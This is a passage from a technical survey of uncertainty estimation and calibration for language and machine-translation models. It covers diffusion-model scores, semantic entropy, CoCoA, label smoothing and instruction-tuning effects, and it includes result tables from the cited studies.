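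In an independent evaluation, Ielanskyi and colleagues found that weighting tokens by importance was counterproductive in most settings. The token-level version of relevance weighting was among the top three scores in only 6% of their question-answering cases, far behind the plain sequence log-probability. Relevance weighting solves the problem of output C only if the weights are right. If the similarity model gave too little weight to a short word such as "not", the score would hide a serious error.

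### Models that do not write from left to right

All the rules so far use p_l, the probability of a token given the tokens before it. A diffusion language model does not produce this number. It starts from a row of masked positions and fills them in over several steps, predicting many at once, so it may choose the last word of a sentence before the second. Each prediction depends on whichever tokens are visible at that step, including later ones. The exact probability of the whole output generally cannot be computed either, because training optimises only a bound on it.

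Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, tested what can replace the chain-rule score. One replacement works on the finished output. It masks a random selection of the L tokens, has the model predict them from the rest, and repeats this N times:

−(1/N) ∑_m (L / l_m) ∑ log p(y_i | z_m, x),

where l_m is the number of masked tokens in round m, z_m is the partly masked output, and the inner sum runs over the masked positions. For "The ship leaves at nine", one round might mask "leaves" and "nine" and another only "ship".

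The other replacements are computed from data produced during generation and need no further passes through the diffusion model. They include the average log-probability of each token at the step when the model commits to it, the number of passes the model needed, and how often it masked tokens again after filling them in. Another kind compares the intermediate drafts with the final text. Uncertainty is low if the drafts have the same meaning as the final text after a few steps, and higher if their meaning keeps changing.

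The PRRs below are for translation into English by LLaDA-1.5, one of four diffusion models in the study. They are calculated from COMET scores over the first half of the rejection curve.

| Score | From French | From German |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability, as for left-to-right models | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Mean token entropy, as for left-to-right models | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Masked log-probability | 0.29 | 0.32 |
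| Masked log-probability per token | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Number of passes | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Log-probability at commitment | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Difference between drafts and final text | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The log-probability at commitment performed best of these, and mean token entropy transferred better than the sequence log-probability. Dividing the masked log-probability by length lowered its PRR on both language pairs. On school mathematics, the same step lowered PRR from 0.23 to −0.02, which is no better than random. This fits the finding that length predicts errors there.

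A method that also compared several sampled translations reached 0.51 and 0.53, but sampling loses the speed that is the main reason to use a diffusion model. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore multiply the commitment score by the difference between drafts and final text. On average over eight datasets, this combined score performed nearly as well as the strongest sampling methods while adding about a hundredth as much computing time.

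Other researchers detect hallucinations from the full record of token entropies over positions and steps. *TRE* (2026) computes a score directly from this record, while *DeMTS* (2026) trains a detector on it, which requires labelled examples. Output length also causes problems here. *DynHD* (2026) points out that these models write into a fixed number of positions, so a short answer leaves many positions filled with padding, whose entropies add noise to the record.

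## Several correct outputs for one input

Equally good translations split the probability between them, so scores computed from token probabilities can indicate high uncertainty even when the meaning is certain. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.2 to each of five translations of "Das Schiff läuft um neun aus", all meaning that the ship leaves at nine. The entropy over the five is −5 × 0.2 × ln 0.2 = ln 5, or about 1.61, the highest possible value for five outputs, although all the probability is on one meaning. Five equally likely translations with different departure times would have the same entropy, but then a translation agency would have good reason to check the sentence.

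### How ambiguity spreads the probability

*Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) measured this effect by comparing translation with grammar correction. A faulty sentence usually has fewer acceptable corrections than a foreign sentence has translations. The models for both tasks had the same architecture and 121 million parameters, so the architecture cannot explain the differences between them.

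They measured a sentence's ambiguity using test sets with several references per sentence. The measure is the average edit distance between two references, the same kind of count that underlies word error rate, divided by the average length of the references. For example, "The ship leaves at nine" and "The ship sails at nine o'clock" differ by one replaced word and one added word, and their average length is 5.5 words, so the ambiguity is 2 / 5.5 ≈ 0.36. By this measure, translation from English into German was more ambiguous than grammar correction at every sentence length.

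They also needed each model's most probable output, which beam search may miss, so they ran an exact search. Each additional token lowers the probability of a partial output, so the search can abandon a partial output once it is less probable than the best complete output found so far, without missing the most probable one. Exact search finished within 1,000 passes through the model for nearly all sentences in grammar correction, but for only about half in translation. Some translations took 100,000 passes or more.

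Beam search missed the most probable translation for more than 20% of the sentences in each of four language pairs, even when it kept 500 partial outputs at each step. In grammar correction, it always found the most probable output when it kept more than 10 partial outputs.

The most probable correction held 40% of the probability on average, and in one test set the best 10 corrections together held more than half for about three quarters of the sentences. In translation, even 1,000 outputs together held at least half of the probability for only a tiny fraction of sentences. Within the English-German test set, the 100 best translations of a sentence also held less probability when its human references differed more (rank correlation −0.53). Longer sentences have more possible translations, which explains part of this correlation, but the trend also appeared among sentences of similar length.

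### Why the most probable translation can be a poor one

Suppose a model gives 90% of its probability to good translations, spread evenly over 900 wordings, each with a probability of 0.001. It gives 0.002 to the fragment "The ship". The fragment is then the most probable single output, although the model is 450 times as likely to produce a good translation as to produce the fragment.

A narrow beam search tends to avoid the fragment by accident. It drops the fragment after two words, when the beginnings of full translations are still far more probable because each has many continuations. A wide beam keeps the fragment until the full translations have grown longer and become less probable than it, so the search returns the fragment. Stahlberg and colleagues observed this effect in translation, where BLEU peaked with 4 partial outputs and then fell dramatically as wider beams favoured short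 translations. In grammar correction, quality levelled off at about 10 partial outputs and did not fall.

Newer models are less sensitive to common decoding choices. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) translated Finnish into English with four models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. COMET scores for beam search and for taking the most probable token at each step differed by at most 0.001. Neither method is guaranteed to find the most probable translation, so it is still unclear whether that translation is better than it was in older models.

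Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses the output with the lowest expected loss instead of the highest probability:

R(y) = E[r(y, y′)],

where y′ is an output drawn from the model and r(y, y′) is the loss from giving y if y′ was the right answer. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, show that choosing the most probable output is a special case. If r is 1 whenever two outputs differ in any way, then R(y) = 1 − P(y | x), which is lowest for the most probable output. This loss treats a correct paraphrase as a complete failure. If r instead decreases as two outputs become more similar, the 900 good translations support one another and the fragment gets little support. The lowest risk can also serve as an uncertainty score, since it is high when no output resembles most of the others.

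### Measuring the similarity of samples

In practice, a program estimates the risk from M samples, which it generates by choosing each token at random according to its probability. The methods differ mainly in how they compare the samples.

Lexical similarity averages the word overlap of all pairs of samples. A simple measure of overlap divides the number of words two outputs share by the number of different words across both. "The ship leaves at nine" and "The vessel departs at 9" share two of eight words, which gives 0.25. "The ship leaves at nine" and "The ship leaves at ten" share four of six, which gives 0.67. The wrong departure time therefore counts as more similar than the correct paraphrase. However, the method works with commercial services that return only text, and it needs almost no computation beyond generating the samples. In their 2024 LM-Polygraph benchmark, Vashurin and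 colleagues rate the computation required as high for every method that compares samples and as low for most scores based on a single output's token probabilities.

Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning before computing the entropy. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, compares pairs of samples, and two samples belong to the same group if each follows from the other. The entropy is

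SE = −∑ (|C_k| / M) ln P(C_k),

where |C_k| is the number of samples in group k and P(C_k) is the estimated probability of the group. The simplest estimate is the group's share of the samples. If eight of ten samples say that the ship leaves at nine and two say ten, semantic entropy is 0.50, however many wordings there are. If all ten agree on the time, it is 0. Comparing ten samples takes up to 90 entailment judgements, because each of the 45 pairs needs one in both directions.

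The grouping does not allow for partial similarity. "The ship leaves at nine" follows from "The ferry leaves at nine", but not the other way round, so the two translations end up in different groups. Longer outputs are more likely to differ in some such detail, and in the extreme case every sample forms its own group. If the method estimates P(C_k) by adding up the probabilities of the samples in a group, as in the CoCoA experiments, semantic entropy then equals Monte Carlo sequence entropy, −(1/M) ∑ ln P(y_i | x), which does not take meaning into account.

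Random sampling also adds noise. If 80% of the probability belongs to one meaning, the share of ten samples with that meaning has a standard deviation of 0.13. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) report considerable variation between runs and many duplicate samples in short question answering. They propose using the candidates from beam search instead. These candidates may represent the possible outputs less well in translation, because even 1,000 of them held little of the probability in experiments by Stahlberg and colleagues.

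### Combining confidence with consistency

Semantic entropy and the average similarity of all pairs describe the whole set of samples, whereas a user receives one output. CoCoA scores that output y by multiplying its uncertainty u(y), computed from token probabilities, by its average difference from the samples:

U(y) = u(y) · (1/M) ∑ (1 − s(y, y_i)),

where s is a similarity between 0 and 1. With u(y) = −ln P(y | x), the translation "The ship leaves at nine", which had a probability of 0.38, has u = 0.97. If its average similarity to the samples is 0.9, the CoCoA score is 0.10. If the average similarity is only 0.5, the score is 0.48.

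Multiplication works better than addition here, probably because the two quantities have different scales. The negative log-probability of a long sentence can exceed 10, so adding the average difference, which is at most 1, changes it little. For German-to-English translation with a Llama model, the log-probability alone had a PRR of 0.456. Adding the average difference raised the PRR to only 0.462, while multiplying raised it to 0.582. When Vashurin and colleagues used the average log-probability per token, whose values are much smaller, addition and multiplication performed almost equally well, at 0.504 and 0.514.

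CoCoA needs M comparisons because it compares the samples only with the chosen output, not with one another. A variant, CoCoA Light, also avoids sampling when the system is in use. It trains a small additional model to predict the average difference between the chosen output and the samples, using the main model's internal representation of that output. The training requires samples but no quality labels, and Vashurin and colleagues report a negligible loss of performance.

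The best similarity function depends on the task. CoCoA normally uses a neural network that reads two sentences together and rates their similarity. For German to English translation, this gave a PRR of 0.583, compared with 0.545 for the word-overlap measure ROUGE-L and 0.467 for an entailment model. For short factual questions, the entailment model was slightly ahead, at 0.606 against 0.598. Entailment is a better guide to agreement between short answers than between translations, as the ferry example would suggest. Vashurin and colleagues warn that general similarity may not fully capture small differences with large consequences, such as an error in a calculation. A wrong departure time could pose the same problem.

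### Results by task

Vashurin and colleagues tested CoCoA with three open models on four question-answering datasets, one summarisation dataset, and translation from French and German into English. The table gives the average PRR for Llama, computed over the first half of the rejection curve. SAR, one of the methods compared, combines the relevance weights described earlier with the similarity between samples.

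| Uncertainty score | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.328 |
| Monte Carlo sequence entropy | 0.310 | 0.323 | 0.033 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.356 | 0.343 | 0.033 |
| Average similarity of all pairs | 0.406 | 0.302 | 0.081 |
| SAR | 0.414 | 0.455 | 0.077 |
| CoCoA with sequence log-probability | 0.451 | 0.519 | 0.378 |

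Grouping samples by meaning improved Monte Carlo sequence entropy by 0.046 on question answering, by 0.020 on translation and not at all on summarisation. This is what one would expect if the entailment model rarely put two long outputs in the same group. On translation, semantic entropy did worse than the plain log-probability of the output, which requires no samples. Vashurin and colleagues similarly report in LM-Polygraph that simple scores based on token probabilities often match methods that need much more computation.

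CoCoA had the best average on each task, but not the best score on every dataset. On multiple-choice questions, it lowered the PRR of the log-probability from 0.508 to 0.485. Those answers have only one wording, so the problem CoCoA addresses doesn't arise. On one set of trivia questions, the average similarity of all pairs had a PRR of 0.622, compared with 0.597 for CoCoA.

Monte Carlo sequence entropy scores 0.323 on translation but only 0.033 on summarisation. One possible reason, among several, is that a source sentence fixes what its translation must say, while two good summaries can select different facts from the same article. The test measured a summary's quality by its agreement with the article, so differences in selection would increase the entropy without lowering the quality. Grouping the summaries by meaning cannot help in this case, because their meanings differ.

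The samples may also have been a poor guide to the summary under evaluation, which was generated by taking the most probable token at each step. Llama's summaries generated this way had an average quality of 0.848, compared with 0.608 for its random samples. The gap was much smaller in translation from German, with COMET scores of 0.870 and 0.816, although the two quality scales are not directly comparable. The differences between the three models are consistent with this explanation. Falcon had the smallest quality gap on summaries (0.108) and the highest PRR for Monte Carlo sequence entropy (0.159), whereas Llama and Mistral had gaps of more than 0.2 and PRRs of 0.033 and 0.007.

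Another experiment supports this explanation for two of the three models. When Vashurin and colleagues evaluated the most probable of the random samples instead, the entropy's PRR on summaries rose to 0.192 for Llama and 0.162 for Mistral, but fell slightly for Falcon. The plain log-probability avoids the problem because it comes from the evaluated summary itself. These explanations remain tentative because they rest on one summarisation dataset and three models.

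### Choosing a representation for the task

Text is hard to average, so Tomov and colleagues convert each sample into a form that suits the task before computing the risk. For the question of which oceans border the USA, each answer becomes a set, such as {Pacific} or {Pacific, Atlantic}. If the loss counts wrongly included and wrongly omitted items, the best set contains every ocean that occurs in at least half of the samples. The model may never have produced this set, which is empty if no ocean occurs that often.

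For translation, each sample becomes a sentence embedding, a vector of length 1 whose direction represents the sentence's meaning. The loss between two embeddings is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The best answer points in the direction of the average embedding μ, and its risk is 1 − ‖μ‖. If two samples have embeddings 60° apart, μ has length 0.87 and the risk is 0.13. At 120°, the length and the risk are both 0.5.

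The method needs M embeddings and no pairwise comparisons. Tomov and colleagues drew 20 samples per input and found that fewer still worked well. But it may not be feasible to turn an average of embeddings into a sentence. To compute COMET, they had to use the sample closest to the average, which scored no better than beam search output. For translation, the method is mostly useful for its uncertainty score.

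That score is the lowest risk over all possible answers. If all correct answers share one representation ℓ*, the score cannot exceed the risk of ℓ*, which is the average distance of the model's outputs from the truth. A high score therefore implies that the outputs are, on average, far from the truth, but a low score does not imply that they are near it, because they may lie close together around a wrong answer. The assumption is also only approximately true of translation, since an embedding model will not give all good translations the same vector, and it may place "at nine" and "at ten" close together.

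Tomov and colleagues compared their score with semantic entropy, SAR, CoCoA and other methods on five kinds of task. Their score had the best average rank on four, including translation, and was competitive on the fifth, questions with a single short answer. Some of the advantage may come from the test, because the quality measure for several tasks was closely related to the distance used to compute the score.

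### Samples that agree on a mistake

Suppose a model translates "Das Schiff läuft um neun aus" word by word and wrongly writes "The ship runs out at nine" in every sample. Lexical similarity is then perfect and semantic entropy is 0. CoCoA is also 0, because the average difference in its formula is 0. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same failure with a mathematics question on which a small model's samples agreed on a wrong answer. The model's internal state still resembled the states associated with uncertainty, so it contained some information that the finished texts did not.

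*The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) names and examines the assumption that agreement among a model's outputs is a sign of confidence. *Uncovering Confident Failures* (2025) adds a measure of disagreement between several models, since a mistake that one model always makes may not occur in the others. Such ensembles can help distinguish inputs that have several correct outputs from inputs that the models lack the knowledge to handle.

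### When the source leaves the answer open

Some ambiguities change the meaning of the translation. The English word "mechanic" does not specify a person's gender, but Spanish requires a choice between "el mecánico" and "la mecánica". If the source sentence does not indicate the gender, a model should divide its probability between the two, and its uncertainty should be higher than for a sentence that does.

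Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, tested this with English sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair". "He" or "she" makes the mechanic's gender clear, while "they" leaves it open. The study translated the sentences into four languages with OPUS-MT, M2M100 and a version of OPUS-MT with reduced gender bias, drew 128 samples for each sentence, and computed similarity-sensitive entropy. This measure uses sentence embeddings to calculate each sample's average similarity to all the samples, takes the negative logarithm of that average, and then averages the results. It doesn't require sorting the samples into groups, and it registers small differences, such as a feminine verb ending after a masculine noun.

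On sentences with a clear gender, a related measure ranked the models much as the accuracy of their gender choices did, with a Kendall rank correlation of −0.58 (negative because lower values of the measure are better). The difference in log-probability between correct and incorrect translations did not correlate with accuracy. The table compares average entropy for clear and open sentences and omits the version with reduced bias.

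| Target language | OPUS-MT, clear | OPUS-MT, open | M2M100, clear | M2M100, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.23 | 1.12 | 1.79 | 1.45 |
| French | 1.79 | 1.43 | 3.22 | 2.78 |
| Ukrainian | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.05 | 2.28 |
| Russian | 1.56 | 1.68 | 1.83 | 2.29 |

Uncertainty rose on the open sentences for Ukrainian and Russian but fell for Spanish and French. When the version with reduced bias is included, it rose in only 5 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The Spanish and French models had the higher COMET scores, so the models that translated better did not represent the ambiguity better.

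For the sentence about the mechanic, OPUS-MT was less certain when the source contradicted a stereotype than when the source left the gender open. With "she", the model used the feminine form in 43 of 128 Spanish samples, and the entropy was 1.64. With "they", every sample was masculine, and the entropy was 0.74, almost the same as the 0.75 for "he".

Reducing the bias did not reliably solve the problem. In Spanish, the mechanic in the open sentence remained masculine in every sample. In Ukrainian, the noun changed from always masculine to always feminine, so the certainty was still unjustified. OPUS-MT and M2M100 date from 2020 and 2021, and the results may not apply to the large language models now used for translation.

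The entropy measured the models' behaviour correctly here, because they produced almost no variation in gender. The fault is in the probabilities the models learned, and comparing samples cannot recover an alternative that a model almost never generates. A test based on translation quality could easily miss this fault. If both "el mecánico" and "la mecánica" count as correct, a confident choice of either looks justified, but a client who knows that the mechanic is a woman would have wanted the system to ask about gender.

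## Calibration of token and sequence probabilities

OPUS-MT produced "el mecánico" in all 128 samples, so its probability for the masculine form was close to 1 even though the source did not specify the mechanic's gender. To test whether such a probability is calibrated, a researcher must first decide how much of the sentence it covers.

### Choosing what to calibrate

Whole-sentence probabilities are so small that nearly all sentences would fall in the lowest-confidence bin of an expected calibration error (ECE) calculation. *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction* (2020) therefore measures calibration on tokens.

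Kuleshov and Liang (2015), in *Calibrated Structured Prediction*, proposed a more general solution. They define an event as any set of possible outputs. The user picks a few events of interest for each input, and the system estimates the probability that the correct output belongs to each. In their example, a program reads the handwritten word "land", and the five events are that the whole word is right and that each of its four letters is right. In translation, an event could be that the departure time is right, or that the translation scores at least 0.8 on COMET. In the COMET case, the set contains every reference that would give the translation at least that score.

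Calibration holds only on average over the events used to measure it. Suppose a model is right half the time at one position and always right at another, equally common position, and assigns a probability of 0.75 at both. It is perfectly calibrated overall because it is right 75% of the time, but it is overconfident at the first position and underconfident at the second. A translation model could likewise look well calibrated on average but be badly calibrated on one kind of token.

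Kuleshov and Liang recalibrate a model by describing each event in held-out data with a few features and training a simple classifier to predict whether the event holds. For handwritten words, the features include the gap between the two best readings and whether the best one is an English word.

Jagannatha and Yu applied this approach to their part-of-speech labeller and other neural language models. For the labeller, they used the two or three most probable labellings of each sentence as events. If the most probable labelling is right for 60% of sentences, using it alone gives the classifier no correct example from the other 40%. Adding more candidates supplies some of the missing correct examples but also adds many wrong labellings.

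Most of the improvement over Platt scaling came from a more flexible fit. Platt scaling, which fits one S-shaped curve to a single input, left an ECE of 16%. Decision trees with the same input reached 2.6%, and the extra features reduced this only to 1.8%. Smaller events were also easier to calibrate. When the events were single names in a text, Platt scaling alone reached 2.0% on one standard dataset.

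When output quality is a matter of degree, researchers can test whether uncertainty scores rank outputs by quality, instead of comparing the scores with how often outputs are correct. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes rank-calibration error, which checks whether outputs with higher uncertainty have lower BLEU or ROUGE scores.

### Six translation models with correct context

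*Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (Kumar and Sarawagi, 2019) measured token calibration in six publicly available models. Five were recurrent networks, an older design, and one was a Transformer. The study used teacher forcing and counted a prediction as correct if it matched the next token in the reference.

Ordinary ECE considers only the most probable token at each position. Beam search also keeps less probable ones, so Kumar and Sarawagi defined a weighted ECE over the whole vocabulary:

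weighted ECE = (1/L) ∑_b | ∑ P(y) · (δ(y) − P(y)) |.

Here L is the number of positions, and the inner sum covers every token y, at any position, whose probability P(y) falls in group b. δ(y) is 1 if y is the correct token and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model always gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the more probable token is right 60% of the time. The ordinary ECE is 0. The weighted ECE is also 0 if the other token is right in the remaining cases, but it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if the other token is never right. The paper's own example doesn't show such a difference, because its three terms add up to 0.50, not the printed 0.42, so the two distributions it compares get the same score.

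The weighted ECE ranged from 2.9% to 9.8%. All five recurrent models were overconfident. On its most confident predictions, the English-to-Vietnamese model had an average confidence of 0.98 but an accuracy of only 0.82. Kumar and Sarawagi found the overconfidence surprising because teacher forcing reproduces the conditions of training. However, a convolutional English-to-French model that they checked separately was well calibrated.

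The end-of-sentence token was the worst calibrated. When one English-to-German model predicted this token with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, it was right only 60% of the time. The recurrent models overestimated the token's probability, and the Transformer underestimated it. The token has little effect on average ECE because each sentence contains only one. But an overestimate can make a translation that stops too early, such as "The ship", more probable than a complete one.

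Kumar and Sarawagi also examined the models' attention to the source words. Attention spread over many source words suggests that the next word is uncertain. The network averages the source words before it computes probabilities, so the probabilities may not reflect this uncertainty. For English to Vietnamese, the ECE was 13.0% when attention was spread out and 9.0% when it was focused. Most of the other models showed a smaller difference in the same direction, but one German-to-English model showed the reverse, except among its confident predictions.

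### Recalibration can change the translation

Kumar and Sarawagi's recalibration method first corrects the end-of-sentence token by adding

log σ(w₁(c − w₂))

to its log-probability. Here c is the input coverage, the share of source tokens that have already received enough attention, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Held-out data determine w₁ and w₂. Suppose they are 10 and 0.7. After "The ship", the model has covered two of the six words of "Das Schiff läuft um neun aus", so the correction multiplies the token's probability by 0.025. Once it has covered all six, the factor is 0.95. The softmax then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

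The method also gives every token its own temperature, which a small network computes from the entropy of the attention and the token's log-probability. The table compares this method with ordinary temperature scaling, which uses one temperature for all tokens.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, their method | ECE, one temperature | BLEU before | BLEU, their method | BLEU, one temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
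| English–Vietnamese | 9.8 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 26.2 | 26.6 | 26.0 |
| English–German, 4 layers | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 26.7 |
| English–German, 8 layers | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 27.6 | 27.5 | 27.4 |
| German–English, GNMT design | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 29.6 | 29.9 | 29.6 |
| German–English, basic design | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 28.8 | 29.0 | 28.7 |
| English–German, Transformer | 2.9 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 28.2 |

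A single temperature reduced the ECE almost as much for the recurrent models, but it made the Transformer's calibration worse. It also lowered BLEU slightly for five of the six models. Temperature scaling can change a translation, even though it never changes a classifier's predicted class.

Kumar and Sarawagi explain this with a two-token example whose correct output is "That's awesome". The model gives "That's" a probability of 0.6 and "It's" 0.4. It gives "awesome" a probability of 0.6 after "That's", and "ok" 0.91 after "It's". "It's ok" therefore has a slightly higher probability than "That's awesome", because 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.364 and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the calibrated probabilities for the first token were 0.7 and 0.3, "That's awesome" would have the higher probability, because 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and 0.3 × 0.91 ≈ 0.27. Calibration would change which sentence ranks first, even though "That's"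 ranks above "It's" either way.

With the original probabilities, widening the beam also makes the output worse. A search that keeps only one partial output chooses "That's" and reaches the correct answer, but a search that keeps two finds the wrong answer, which is slightly more probable.

Applying one temperature to the probabilities of complete sentences would preserve their ranking. But Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) point out in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* that this is computationally infeasible because it requires a sum over all possible outputs. In practice, systems rescale the token probabilities at each position separately, which can change the ranking of sentences.

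Recalibration also reduced the loss of quality from wide beams in five of the six models. For the Transformer, widening the beam from 4 to 12 lowered BLEU by 1.2 points before recalibration and by 0.4 after it. For the sixth, the eight-layer German model, widening the beam from 10 to 80 lowered BLEU by 0.5 points before recalibration and by 0.6 after it. The evidence is limited because the recalibration was fitted using examples from the same development data used for the test.

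Kumar and Sarawagi also tested calibration on whole translations, using BLEU in place of exact correctness. They drew 100 samples for each source sentence and averaged the output's BLEU scores against them. If the model is calibrated, this expected BLEU should match the actual score against the reference. Recalibrating the token probabilities reduced the average gap between the two from 7.3 to 0.9 points for English to Vietnamese and from 5.8 to 3.4 for the four-layer German model.

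For the Transformer, the gap stayed at 98.8 because its samples were nearly identical. Such similar samples are hard to reconcile with the experiments by Stahlberg and colleagues, in which even 1,000 translations rarely accounted for half of the probability. A fault in the sampling may be the cause.

### Calibration on the model's own output

In *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2020) found that an English-to-German Transformer's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 1.39 percentage points under teacher forcing and 15.83 points on the model's own output.

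Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to exposure bias. The model trains only on correct previous tokens but generates from its own, so training never corrects the probabilities it gives after a mistake.

However, Wang and colleagues also judged correctness differently in the two conditions. They labelled tokens in the model's own translations with translation edit rate (TER), a relative of word error rate that counts moving a block of words as one edit. This reduces the penalty for reordering, as in "At nine the ship leaves" for "The ship leaves at nine", but TER still counts "departs" as wrong if the reference has "leaves".

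Even a perfect model would show a gap with such labels. Suppose human translators use two five-token wordings of a sentence equally often, and the two share no tokens. A model that matches these frequencies exactly gives the first token a probability of 0.5 and each later token a probability of 1. Under teacher forcing, its ECE is 0. When it generates its own translation, the reference has the other wording half the time, and all five tokens then count as wrong. The first token's confidence of 0.5 still equals its accuracy, but the other four have a confidence of 1 and match the reference only half the time. The ECE is therefore 4/5 × 0.5 = 40%, although every translation is correct.

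Real alternatives usually share many words, so the effect in practice should be smaller. The figure of 15.83 combines this effect with exposure bias, and the experiment does not separate them. If the model's mistakes accumulated, overconfidence should increase towards the end of a sentence, but Wang and colleagues found no such trend. They found that overconfident tokens tended to coincide with mistranslations. But they identified the mistranslations with the same TER labels, so this does not show how accurate the labels are.

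Results differ when humans label the errors. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) studied two large language models, Llama 3 70B and Aya 23, translating from English into five languages. Annotators had marked the errors in each translation. The ECE of the token probabilities averaged 10% for Llama and 15% for Aya, close to the gap that Wang and colleagues found.

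However, Llama was underconfident, meaning that its tokens were right more often than their probabilities implied, whereas the 2020 model was mostly overconfident. One likely reason is that annotators accept any correct wording, so a token that shares its probability with a synonym still counts as right. The results for Japanese fit this explanation, because annotators marked the fewest errors there and Aya and Llama both had their highest ECE, at 27% and 14%.

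It is therefore unclear how much noisy labels inflated the earlier figure. The models and languages also differ. Measuring the effect of the labels directly would require human labels for the 2020 model's output. Marashian and colleagues warn against using TER labels in place of human annotation because the two do not agree reliably.

Good calibration was also easy to achieve without finding many errors. A confidence score based on token entropy had an ECE of 6% for Aya and 5% for Llama, but its F1 score for finding wrong tokens, which balances missed errors against false alarms, was only 0.13 for both models. The score of a random baseline suggests that annotators marked about one token in 20 as wrong, so even a constant confidence of 0.95 would have an ECE near 0.

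Marashian and colleagues also asked the models to rate each word on a six-step scale from "very uncertain" to "very certain". These ratings had an ECE of 12% for Aya and 9% for Llama, slightly better than the token probabilities. The ratings barely correlated with the probabilities (0.05 and 0.12), so combining the two might find more errors than either alone.

### Label smoothing

In ordinary training, a model can always reduce its loss by moving the probability of the reference token closer to 1, which encourages overconfidence. Label smoothing lowers the reference token's target, for example to 0.9, and shares the remaining 0.1 among all other tokens. Kumar and Sarawagi attribute their Transformer's slight underconfidence to training with label smoothing.

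Wang and colleagues retrained their English-to-German model with and without label smoothing and varied dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The ECE figures are for the model's own output with a beam size of 10. The last two columns give the percentages of overestimated and underestimated predictions.

| Training | BLEU, beam 10 | BLEU, beam 100 | ECE | Overestimated | Underestimated |
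|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.03 | 22.90 | 25.49 | 58.3 | 9.6 |
| Label smoothing | 24.51 | 24.58 | 14.99 | 42.3 | 17.3 |
| Dropout | 27.52 | 26.93 | 20.75 | 52.3 | 10.1 |
| Both | 27.65 | 27.68 | 14.26 | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Dropout and graduated smoothing | 27.76 | 28.07 | 5.07 | 29.1 | 31.6 |

Label smoothing added little to BLEU when the model already used dropout and the beam was narrow. Widening the beam to 100 lowered BLEU by 0.6 points without smoothing but did not change it with smoothing. This supports Kumar and Sarawagi's claim that miscalibration contributes to the drop in BLEU with wide beams.

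Wang and colleagues introduced graduated smoothing, which adjusts each token's target according to the confidence of a model already trained with ordinary smoothing. It lowers the reference token's target probability by 0.3 where that confidence is above 0.7, by 0.1 where it is between 0.3 and 0.7, and not at all below 0.3. This reduced the ECE to 5.07% but more than doubled the percentage of underestimated predictions. The TER labels count some correct wordings as errors, so the lower ECE may partly reflect a better match with those labels, and human annotators might find the same model underconfident.

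Model size had a smaller effect. Making the whole network wider raised the ECE from 14.26% to 16.09%. Widening only the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, raised it to 14.83% and gave a better BLEU score.

### What changed with large language models

After learning to predict text, large language models usually go through instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests. Several studies find that this tuning harms calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found significantly worse calibration after tuning in a range of open models. Label smoothing during tuning helped preserve calibration, but much less in some settings. They link this difference to the size of the model's internal representations and vocabulary.

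*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found the same damage to calibration in every language it tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data. These results come from multiple-choice questions, where one token can be the whole answer, so they are only indirect evidence about translation.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration over the meanings of answers. They sampled several answers to each question and used another language model to reduce each answer to a short form, so that "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" counted as the same. They took the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Models without instruction tuning were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a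 sentence. Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning broke this calibration, and so did asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering.

Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation from the training loss. Suppose a model gives its answers 70% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from those answers would reduce the loss, so training should remove the error. But the model can make this correction only if it can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to end up with a given answer. That is difficult when the answer depends on reasoning it has not yet written. They prove parts of this argument and support the rest with experiments. They do not test translation, where most sentences cannot be reduced to a short answer like "Paris".

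Calibration also varies by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3 had an average ECE of 4.6% on exam questions in English and 23.1% in 14 other languages. Seven of the eight model families tested were better calibrated in English. The gap was only 1.6 points for Qwen3, which was trained on text in 119 languages. A temperature fitted on English output may therefore be wrong for other languages.

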